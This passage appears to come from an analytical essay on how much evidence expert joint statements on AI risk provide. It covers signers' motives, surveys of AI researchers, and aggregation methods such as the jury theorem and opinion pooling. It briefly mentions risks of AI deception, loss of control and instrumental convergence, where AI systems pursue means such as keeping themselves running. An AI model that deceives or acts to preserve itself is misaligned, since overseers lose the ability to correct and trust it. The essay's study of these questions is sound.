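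The commenters are also unrepresentative of the signers as a group. Of the 533 signers from Anthropic, 22 (4%) left a comment, compared with 14 of the 62 from Meta (23%). About 7% of named signers commented, but 2% of the 267 anonymous signers did. People with something unusual to say may have been more likely to comment, and everyone who did knew that colleagues and officials might read their comments. Someone who signed mainly because a manager had signed would have had little reason to say so in a comment.

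### Signers of petitions in other fields

In 2019, three scientists published a commentary in *Nature* that urged researchers to abandon "statistical significance", a label for results that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Another 854 scientists signed in support. For *Petitions in scientific argumentation*, Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019) sent these signatories ten multiple-choice questions, and 248 (29%) replied.

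Only 15% of the respondents agreed with every word of the commentary, while 78% agreed with most of it. About 17% had signed based on a summary, without reading a draft. The commentary called for researchers to abandon the label across science, but only 38% thought this was appropriate for every field, while another 50% thought it was appropriate for their own field and perhaps others. Many signers therefore seem to have supported a narrower proposal than the one they signed.

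Hardwicke and Ioannidis also checked the signers' own papers. In a random sample of 100 signers, 62 had published quantitative data in 2018, and 43 of those 62 had used the label or a similar phrase in their latest such paper. They may still have been sincere when they signed, since they could have changed their minds after publishing or used the phrase to satisfy a journal.

A month later, Diaz-Quijano, Calixto and da Silva surveyed the same 854 people for *How feasible is it to abandon statistical significance?* (2020) and received 151 usable replies. About 65% strongly agreed with retiring the label and 32% partly agreed. Yet 42% were neutral about using it in future papers or expected to do so. As with the pause letter, many people had signed a request they didn't expect everyone to follow, and here they didn't expect to follow it themselves.

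The two surveys seem to disagree about why people signed because the researchers asked different questions. Hardwicke and Ioannidis asked what benefits signing would bring, and 83% of respondents had felt that it would draw attention to the argument, while 31% had felt that it would make the argument more convincing. In the later survey, Diaz-Quijano and colleagues asked what had influenced the decision and didn't offer publicity as an option. There, 94% said they had signed because of the arguments against statistical significance. A scientist who found the arguments convincing and wanted more people to hear them could truthfully give both answers. Someone who saw only the earlier survey might think that the signers were mainly campaigners, and someone who saw only the later one might think that they had no interest in campaigning.

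Daniel Klein and Stewart Dompe of George Mason University put more detailed questions to the economists who signed an October 2006 statement in favour of raising the US minimum wage to $7.25 an hour. They asked the signers to explain their thinking and published the answers in *Reasons for Supporting the Minimum Wage* (2007). Only 95 of the 659 signers took part, or about 14%. The response rate may have been low partly because the answers were not anonymous and Klein told the signers that he opposed the minimum wage.

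One signer, the economist Lane Vanderslice, published the whole questionnaire with his answers. According to his *Letters from the Editor*, it first asked how the minimum wage increase would benefit workers and the economy, as the statement claimed. It listed four ways the increase might work through the labour market, such as making up for workers' weaker bargaining skills, and asked separately about broader social and political effects. It then asked signers to mark six possible drawbacks as significant, minor or false, and to say whether a minimum wage restricts liberty.

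Vanderslice chose three of the four labour-market mechanisms, added his own and agreed there would also be political benefits. He rated five of the drawbacks as minor. His signature couldn't have revealed any of this. The questionnaire could also identify an economist who expected serious job losses but supported the increase for reasons of fairness, and one who expected no job losses.

Such answers are easy to misread without the questions. *Economists for a Hike in the Minimum Wage*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quoted several, including "Economic justice for low income people", as reasons that had little to do with economics. Reason then published a correction, because the economists had been answering the question about social and political effects.

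### Strategic and social motives

People have a strategic motive for signing if they want their signature to have some effect, such as press coverage or a new law. They have a social motive if they sign because of their relationships with other people, for example out of loyalty to a friend who asked them. People with either motive can also believe the text. John Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly to create common knowledge, and he also thinks that AI companies should start designing ways to coordinate. Vardi's motive was strategic too, but he disagreed with most of what he signed.

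Organisers have similar motives. In *Economists' petitions* (Marginal Revolution, 2010), the economist Tyler Cowen wondered whether institutions collect economists' signatures to influence the world, to show which economists are on their side, or to have an excuse to contact them. He disliked signing petitions, partly because he didn't understand "the game" he was playing by doing so.

Few people admit to social motives. In the survey by Diaz-Quijano and colleagues, nine of the 151 respondents said that the prestige of the commentary's writers had influenced them, and 12 mentioned the journal's prestige. Nobody gave either as their only reason. The true numbers may be higher, since scientists like to think that arguments persuade them.

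Researchers can look for indirect evidence of people's reasons in what else they sign. For *Economist Petitions* (2010), Hedengren, Klein and Milton collected 35 American petitions with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 economists. They classified 15 of the petitions as increasing liberty and 13 as reducing it, and found that very few active signers supported both kinds. Economists who sign whatever their political side is signing would produce this pattern, but so would economists with consistent views about markets, so the finding doesn't show that they signed out of loyalty rather than judgment.

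*Pacing the Frontier* has the same ambiguity. Almost half of the signers on 28 July worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive and several co-founders had signed, according to Fortune. OpenAI had said, in a statement quoted by Zvi, that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Employees of both companies could therefore sign without opposing their employer, and some may have hoped to please it. But Anthropic may also attract people who were already worried about AI. The 267 anonymous signers are better evidence of private belief, because they could expect little public credit.

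### How to check the signers' motives

A reader who wants to know why people signed a statement can start with the sources that take the least work:

1. Search for signers' own posts about their decision, and note the dates. Posts from before the press coverage are best, because later ones may be responses to critics.
2. Read any comments attached to the statement. Compare the commenters with the full list of signers by employer, seniority and anonymity.
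3. Interview a random sample of signers, or send them a questionnaire. Ask for their reasons in their own words first, and then ask about every premise, including those they didn't mention.

The next step is to put the answers in a coding sheet, a table that records the same information about each signer. It should separate belief in the conclusion from belief in each premise, and both from strategic and social motives. Here are three signers as an example:

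| | O'Callahan | Vardi | Micah Carroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Pause letter | Pause letter | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Wants what the text requests | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Development is too fast | Yes | Yes | Fears so |
| People could lose control of AI | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| People could misuse AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI could concentrate power | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
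| Strategic motive | Wants more attention for the risks | Valued a public statement by technology leaders | Not stated |
| Social motive | Denies being a fan of the organisers | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" has to be a separate answer from "no". Otherwise the sheet would show all three people rejecting the idea that AI could concentrate power, when none of them was asked about it. That mistake could create the appearance of a discursive dilemma among signers who don't disagree about anything. It also helps if two people fill in the sheet separately and compare results, since many comments are as hard to classify as Achiam's.

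Interviewers should ask for probabilities where they can. Koppel would oppose building more powerful AI even at a 1% risk of extinction, so a "no" to the question "Do you expect AI to cause extinction?" would hide his main reason for signing. Interviewers should also ask whether the signer would still have signed if a given premise were false. O'Callahan's post suggests he would have signed even without the risk of extinction, because he thought the social and economic problems were reason enough. Most signers who left comments don't answer this question in them, even when they give a reason.

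## Comparing signers with the wider field of experts

Even if every signer explained their reasons, readers still wouldn't know what the experts who didn't sign think. Finding out whether signers are typical of the field requires a survey of experts who weren't selected for their views.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found 165,226 different authors across 43,325 AI-related papers from January 2020 to February 2024. If just 1% of them agreed with a statement, its organisers could still collect more than 1,600 signatures. A list of 1,000 names could therefore come from a field where nearly everyone agreed or from one where hardly anyone did.

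People who respond to an invitation may also differ from those who ignore it. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before he spoke, audience members said whether they agreed with the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 93% of the 89 people tracked did. When pollsters put the same sentence to 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed, and about 40% agreed in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Some of the gap may reflect changes in opinion over time, but much of it probably reflects who chose to attend the talk.

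Surveys of the whole field reduce this problem but don't remove it, because people still choose whether to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take a survey in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole.

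### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) emailed a random selection of 99,516 authors. The team analysed answers from 4,260 of them, or about 4%. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6% because it counts everyone who started the survey. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 written answers and sorted them into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gives the full list. These are the most common worries and the ones closest to the routes in joint statements:

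| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the last figure a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It is a good corrective to the assumption that the field shares the signers' priorities, but it doesn't show that the other 97% think extinction is impossible or even unlikely. Respondents could name only one worry, so a researcher who wrote "jobs" was not denying the others. She might give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about unemployment because she considers it almost certain.

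The figure also depends on how the team categorized answers. It counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but put "Eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment and "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. Existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, safety and advanced AI add up to as much as 12%, more than any single row in the table. But combining categories also raises the share for misuse. Karanam found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Misuse therefore comes first either way, though combining categories reduces its lead from a factor of three to about two or more.

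The survey and the extinction statement don't contradict each other. If 3.4% of all 165,226 authors would name existential risk first, that is about 5,600 researchers, many times the number of AI scientists who signed the statement.

Respondents were optimistic overall. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. They may still have thought the risks were large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits. The heads of AI companies who signed the extinction statement seem to hold a similar view.

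### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The survey that Dietterich declined was the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. Its 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. One version of a question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used these results as the human benchmark for the answers of 241 AI models.

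*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, an analysis of the previous survey, explains that a median of 5% means the researcher in the middle sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. People often misread it as meaning that 5% of researchers expect one. The mean is higher because a minority give very high estimates. For example, if nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The typical respondent is therefore much less worried than the mean suggests, but someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction still accepts the extinction statement's presupposition that the risk exists.

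Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change people's estimates of risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 10% for the median estimates of extinction risk in surveys of AI researchers. The 10% comes from a version of the question about humans being unable to control future AI systems. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many gave rough impressions instead of calculated probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a much larger effect in a 2023 survey on existential risk, where the wording of one question changed people's estimates by a factor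 of 750,000.

The threshold for a "catastrophe" matters too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw one another's ratings and reasons before revising their own. Assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. It gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, a 21.5% chance. Assuming practical safeguards, it still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

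These numbers describe something much milder than extinction, so they are less alarming than they look next to a 5% chance of extinction with no deadline. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion in damage, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anything close to extinction. The study also reports means, which a few very worried experts can pull up.

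The five risks that the panel rated most severe include weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power and competition between developers. The panel as a whole takes several routes to catastrophe seriously, but its individual members may not. Suppose a third of the experts gave misuse a 45% chance and the other routes none, another third did the same for loss of control, and the rest did so for concentration of power. Each route would average 15%, just as it would if every expert gave every route 15%. In the first case the experts would be divided like Ada, Ben and Cora, while in the second they would agree on the probability of each route. Saeri's team has published its data, so readers can check which case is closer to the truth.

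Experts can disagree on such ratings because of facts or values, and the Delphi scale does not separate the two. It puts a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and global democratic collapse on the same level, although the study acknowledges that they may not be equally bad. Two people who expected the same future could therefore rate it differently. This problem was clearest for harm to AI systems themselves. The scale had no place for it, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several said that their ratings reflected uncertainty about this framing, not how much they thought the risk mattered.

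Even perfect agreement between experts would leave a lot of uncertainty about factual questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute project, differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

Experts can agree that a risk deserves concern without thinking it likely. In a survey that Severin Field published in 2025, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance can agree with that. By contrast, IFLScience's *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause Catastrophic Outcomes* describes a survey in which 36% found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". Some respondents wrote that they would have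 agreed with milder wording. The two results could be used to support opposite headlines about whether most experts are worried.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about the arguments for concern. Only 21% of his respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Perhaps hearing the arguments makes people more concerned, or perhaps people who aren't worried don't read them. The Harvard event somewhat supports the first explanation. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability of extinction after the talk and none gave a lower one. But none of the ten self-described experts gave a higher probability, and two gave a lower one, so the arguments may mainly persuade newcomers.

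Estimates from individual researchers are even harder to compare because each comes with its own conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Williams might give similar answers to the same question, since Hubinger's figure may allow for government intervention.

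Most of the larger surveys are also getting old. The UCL answers date from the summer of 2024, and the median of 5% is older still. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed in September that the conditions behind such estimates had changed dramatically in a year, as AI became more autonomous and better at hacking and at speeding up AI research. Researchers may now be more worried, or some may be less worried because they have lived with capable systems for longer, but only a new survey with the old wording could show how their views have changed.

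### Frontier labs and universities

*Pacing the Frontier* rests on the premise that automated AI research could make progress too fast to understand or control, which the UCL question hardly covered. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

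That is 80% of the participants, but it is weak evidence of what share of the field accepts the premise. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and others through related workshops. The remaining ten participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who study a danger usually take it more seriously than their colleagues do, and these interviews were about that danger. The study is much better evidence of how informed people reason about the premise than of how many accept it.

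Most of the participants, 17 in all, described automation beginning in a similar way, with AI first helping programmers, then taking over parts of the research, and finally running whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical than frontier-lab researchers about explosive growth, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. The sample included 11 current or former frontier-lab researchers and nine academics, five of them PhD students, so it can suggest a split but not how wide it is.

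The UCL survey found no such split over existential risk. About the same share of researchers named it in industry as in academia. The two results are compatible because most AI companies are not frontier labs, and an academic who doubts that AI progress will accelerate dramatically can still worry about extinction for other reasons.

Frontier-lab researchers have one clear advantage: they use unreleased models and can see how much of their own work AI already does. But people who expect AI to be transformative are more likely to take jobs at these labs, and the labs gain when investors share that expectation. Interviews can't separate the effect of better information on researchers' views from the effect of who applies for the job.

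Some forecasts have already come due, so they provide a partial check. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly expected much slower progress than lab leaders' warnings implied. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of very hard coding problems in 2026. Results that came out after the survey closed suggested that this was much too low. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round, in which the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, expected this by 2028. The labs therefore seem to have been closer to the truth about the speed of progress so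 far. They could still be wrong about an explosion, because progress could be fast for years without feeding on itself.

The split matters for *Pacing the Frontier* because all of its signers work at frontier companies. They may be right about automation, but their agreement can't show that academics share their view. An academic who doesn't share it might still accept the statement's hedged wording.

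Concentration of power was among the concerns interview participants raised most often, but few comments on *Pacing the Frontier* mention it. One likely reason is that the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and included questions about who would have access to the most capable systems.

### Whether to slow down

A majority of AI researchers may now favour a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only about 35% of survey respondents wanted slower progress, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Another 27% were happy with the pace at the time, which leaves about 38% who wanted faster progress, including 15.6% who wanted it much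 faster.

The UCL survey dates from between the two. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. But people who are content with the current pace would also disagree with going as fast as possible, so the 40% includes some who don't want a slowdown.

These results are consistent with a large shift in opinion since 2023, but differences in wording could account for a gap of this size. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five differently worded national polls of the American public from a single year. The share who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, a wider range than the difference between 35% and a bare majority. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want somewhat slower development with people who want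 a ban. "Frontier" development excludes most of what AI researchers do, so a researcher at a small university might support slowing down OpenAI's work but not her own.

Even a clear majority for slowing down would leave the reasons open, as the signatures on the pause letter did.

### What the field shares and where it divides

The premise with the broadest support is that people will misuse AI. It leads the UCL list, and the Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks above 10% even with practical safeguards. Most researchers also seem to accept that AI carries some risk of an extreme disaster, since half of those in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. A statement that relies on either premise therefore relies on a view that is common in the field.

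There is also wide support for more oversight. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts who, like the public, wanted more regulation. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, but they were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, Brandt and Segal found a similar pattern among foreign policy experts, who disagreed about almost everything except that nobody was prepared to govern the AI that could be coming.

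Researchers disagree much more about how powerful AI will become, how soon, and whether it will accelerate its own development. In a survey of 475 AAAI members cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Many frontier-lab employees would disagree, and progress since the survey has strengthened their case. Researchers also disagree about whether preventing extinction should take priority over addressing more familiar harms. Statements that depend on a position in these disputes warrant the most caution, because even a long list of signers may come mainly from one side.

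None of these surveys shows which combinations of premises individual experts hold. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey that would help, by asking experts in the United States and China which AI risks they believe in and which remedies look most promising for each. The paper predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but says the survey could also reveal unexpected agreement within and between the two countries. If such a survey also asked whether respondents had signed any joint statements, readers could compare signers with other respondents on each premise.

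## Estimating how much evidence the signatures provide

Surveys and joint statements both show what experts believe. A reader without expertise also needs to know how much the experts' beliefs should change her own, which depends on how likely they would have been to hold those beliefs if the beliefs were false.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an expert would sign a statement with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Her signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so a reader who sees it should multiply their odds that the statement is true by 2.3. A reader who began at 50% should move to 70%, and one who began at 10% should move to about 21%.

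If an expert would sign whether or not the statement is true, her signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind, however distinguished she is. List makes the same point in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* about a medical test that always comes back negative, which is useless even though it gives the right answer for every healthy patient.

Nobody has measured how often AI experts are right about catastrophes, so the numbers in the following examples are only illustrations.

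### How a large majority can be wrong

One signature with a ratio of 2.3 is weak evidence, but joint statements have hundreds of signatures. According to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a large group can be very reliable even if its members are mediocre judges. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a claim, each has the same chance of being right, somewhere between 50% and 100%, and nobody's chance depends on whether the others are right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 92% in a group of 11, and more than 99.99% in a group of 101.

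The theorem requires voters to be more likely than chance to be right about the claim they vote on. Experts who are good at judging each route to catastrophe may still be bad at judging whether any route exists.

Suppose there are three possible routes, and AI could be catastrophic if at least one is real. Each expert has a 0.7 probability of being right about each route, regardless of whether she is right about the others.

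- **No route is real.** An expert rejects all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. She therefore accepts at least one with probability 0.657, and signs a false statement.
- **Exactly one route is real.** An expert rejects all three only if she misses the real one and is right about the other two, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. She therefore signs with probability 0.853.

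If no route is real, each expert is more likely than not to reach the wrong conclusion, so the jury theorem implies that the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong. A majority of three experts accepts the false conclusion 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so more than 99.9% of the time.

One signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.853/0.657, or about 1.3, while a direct report from the same expert that a particular route is real has a ratio of 2.3. The ratios of independent experts multiply, so the difference grows quickly with the number of experts. Ten signatures have a combined ratio of about 14, while ten reports that the same route is real have one of about 4,800.

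Each signature provides less evidence as the number of routes grows. With five routes, 83% of experts would sign even if none of the routes were real, and the ratio falls to 1.1. Experts are therefore more likely to sign a broad statement that AI could be catastrophic in some way by mistake than a narrow one.

Two of the example's assumptions make the signatures weaker evidence. First, it treats experts' mistakes about different routes as independent. Real experts' mistakes are probably correlated, since someone who is pessimistic about one route is likely to be pessimistic about the others. Suppose the same 30% of experts would accept every false route, and any real one too. Then 30% sign if no route is real and 70% sign if one is, and the ratio returns to 2.3. Second, the experts could be more accurate. List shows that the problem with large majorities arises only when experts' accuracy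 on each route is below a threshold, which is about 79% for three routes. Above that, an expert will usually reject all three when none is real.

A reader could also learn more from the same votes by using the exact share of experts who accept the conclusion. In the original example, about 66% accept it if no route is real and about 85% if one is. A share above 76% is evidence for the conclusion and a lower share is evidence against it, so a 70% majority for the claim that AI could be catastrophic should make a reader less worried. But a joint statement gives only the number of signers, not the share of experts who agree.

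### Voting on the routes or on the conclusion

These numbers seem to favour a premise-based procedure, in which experts vote on each route and derive the conclusion from the results. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) found in *Democratic answers to complex questions* that this procedure is always better than voting directly on the conclusion at reaching the truth for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake about any premise. If most experts are right about all the premises, then most are right about each one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a different majority may be right about each premise.

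If only the final answer matters, voting on the premises is still usually better. Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the work, uses the example of a university department deciding whether a candidate is good enough at both teaching and research to deserve tenure. Voting on the conclusion can do better when the department is small, its members are poor judges, and few candidates deserve tenure, because members who misjudge the candidate's teaching or research will often still be right to vote against tenure.

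Their results also apply to claims that need only one true premise, such as the claim that AI could be catastrophic. Here, mistakes are harmless when some route is real, because an expert who picks the wrong route still reaches the right conclusion. With three experts who are each right about each route 70% of the time, these are the chances that the group's answer is correct:

| | Vote on each route | Vote on the conclusion |
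|---|---|---|
| No route is real | 48% | 27% |
| Exactly one route is real | 87% | 94% |

Voting on the conclusion is therefore better only for someone who already thinks there is at least a 74% chance that one of the routes is real. With 101 experts, this exception disappears because voting on the routes gives the right answer almost every time in both cases.

List describes a more important exception, which also holds for large groups. Experts can sometimes tell that something is wrong but not what. Suppose that if one of three routes is real, each expert has a 60% chance of noticing the danger, but only a 30% chance of naming the right route and a 15% chance of naming each of the others. If there is no danger, each expert has a 60% chance of saying so. A large group that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly get it right. If the group votes on the routes instead, no route will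 get much more than 30% of the votes, so the group will announce there is no danger even when there is.

In one of List's examples, climate scientists are better at detecting global warming than at identifying its cause. In another, the board of a space agency must decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Most members may correctly sense a risk but suspect different components. If they vote on the components one by one, each will pass, and the board will approve a dangerous launch.

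So the evidence from a vote depends on what the experts are good at. An expert who expects trouble without a particular route in mind is like a member of List's board, but one who predicts trouble only because they have worked out that AI could help make a particular virus is more like a voter in the first illustration.

The choice of what to vote on also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When one real route is enough for a catastrophe, voting on the conclusion produces more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers than voting on the routes. A government that would rather prepare unnecessarily than miss a catastrophe has some reason to prefer a vote on the conclusion, even if that vote is less accurate overall.

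A premise-based procedure has another weakness, which Bovens and Rabinowicz call instability. Its result can depend on how finely the group divides the premises. Most experts might reject "terrorists will misuse AI" and most might reject "governments will misuse AI", while most accept that at least one of them will. Misuse then counts as a real route if the group votes on it as a whole, but not if it votes on terrorists and governments separately.

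### Combining probabilities

Experts who give probabilities provide more information than experts who say yes or no, but somebody still has to combine their answers. Suppose there are three routes, and each of three experts fears a different one most. Each gives a 20% chance to the route she fears most and a 1% chance to each of the other two, and all agree that the routes are independent. The chance that at least one route is real is 1 minus the chance that none is, so each expert puts the overall chance at 1 − 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 21.6%.

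A reader could combine their answers in at least four ways:

| Method | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| Average the three overall chances | 21.6% |
| Average the chances for each route, then combine the routes | 20.4% |
| Average the log-odds for each route, then combine the routes | 8.3% |
| Use each expert's figure for the route she fears, then combine the routes | 48.8% |

**Averaging the overall chances** is the simplest method and keeps the figure everyone agrees on. It makes sense if the experts judge the overall chance better than they judge the routes, as in List's shuttle example.

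**Averaging each route first** gives (20% + 1% + 1%)/3, or 7.3% per route. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, defend starting with the premises like this. They point out that the natural way to estimate the chance of "rain or heat" is to estimate the chance of rain, the chance of heat and how correlated the two are, and that a group could reason in the same order. They are also willing to give up an agreed conclusion, because they share Mongin's worry that the agreement could be spurious.

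In this example the method changes the answer by only about one percentage point, but the difference can be much larger. If each expert were certain of her own route and thought the others impossible, all three would be certain of a catastrophe. Averaging their probabilities for each route would give each route a one-in-three chance and catastrophe a 70% chance.

**Averaging log-odds** gives much more weight to the sceptics. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Taking logarithms, averaging them and converting back gives 2.9% for each route. The best argument for this method is that it handles new evidence consistently. If all three experts receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 for one route, the combined figure for that route becomes 10.5%, whether the reader averages before or after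 the experts update. With ordinary averaging, the figure is 24% if the reader averages first and 19% if the experts update first.

But the method is very sensitive to small probabilities. If the experts had given 0.01% instead of 1% to the routes they doubt, the overall chance would fall from 8.3% to 0.4%, while ordinary averaging would still give almost 19%. It would be unwise to let such small differences decide the result, because few people can tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand when they think about AI, and survey answers about extinction can change greatly with the wording of the question.

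**Trusting each expert on the route she fears** makes sense if she has studied that route and her 1% figures for the others are little more than guesses. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, note that it is unclear how individual expertise should affect a group's judgment, and here the experts' fields make a very large difference. If the nine probabilities stay the same but each expert specialises in a route that she gives 1%, and fears one in a colleague's field, then trusting the specialists gives an overall chance of 3%.

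A theorem by Dietrich and List rules out this kind of trust under two conditions. The combined probability for each route must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that route, and the group must be certain that at least one of two routes is real whenever every expert is certain of it. For logically unconnected routes like these, the group then has to use the same formula for every route, so it can't defer to a different specialist on each. Otherwise it could overrule a conclusion that every expert shares, as in Nehring's example.

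A reader who has only a list of names can't use any of the last three methods, because she doesn't know what the signers think about each route. Even if she knew that every signer put the chance at 21.6%, the right estimate could be anywhere from 3% to 49%, depending on what information each signer has.

### How much each extra signer adds

All these examples assume that experts make their mistakes independently, which is the least plausible assumption for signers of the same statement. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice should respond when many experts agree, and considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The number of followers adds nothing to the guru's credibility. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible coming from four people than from one if all four heard it from the same source.

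Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Suppose Xavier believes a claim and Yolanda then agrees with him. The combined ratio is Xavier's ratio multiplied by this one:

*probability that Yolanda agrees with Xavier if the claim is true ÷ probability that she agrees with him if it is false*

If Yolanda is a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and she adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if she follows Xavier 80% of the time whether or not he is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Yolanda adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with Xavier when he is right than when he is wrong.

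She can meet this condition by having her own evidence, such as a separate experiment. She can also meet it by checking Xavier's argument for flaws that he missed and accepting it only because she finds none. Experts therefore don't have to work in isolation to add weight, as long as they are capable of rejecting the argument.

Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts who think for themselves is better evidence of truth than the same agreement among experts who defer to each other. Whether this holds depends on what is kept equal, because experts who influence one another will agree more often both when a claim is true and when it is false. Their agreement is weaker evidence only if the influence increases agreement on false claims by a larger factor than agreement on true ones.

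Dellsén also distinguishes what an expert believes from what she should report as an expert. A doctor giving a second opinion should report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she privately gives some weight to the first doctor's diagnosis. Signers of a joint statement don't say which kind of opinion they are giving. If Yolanda signed partly because Xavier did, a reader who counts both names in full counts some of Xavier's evidence twice.

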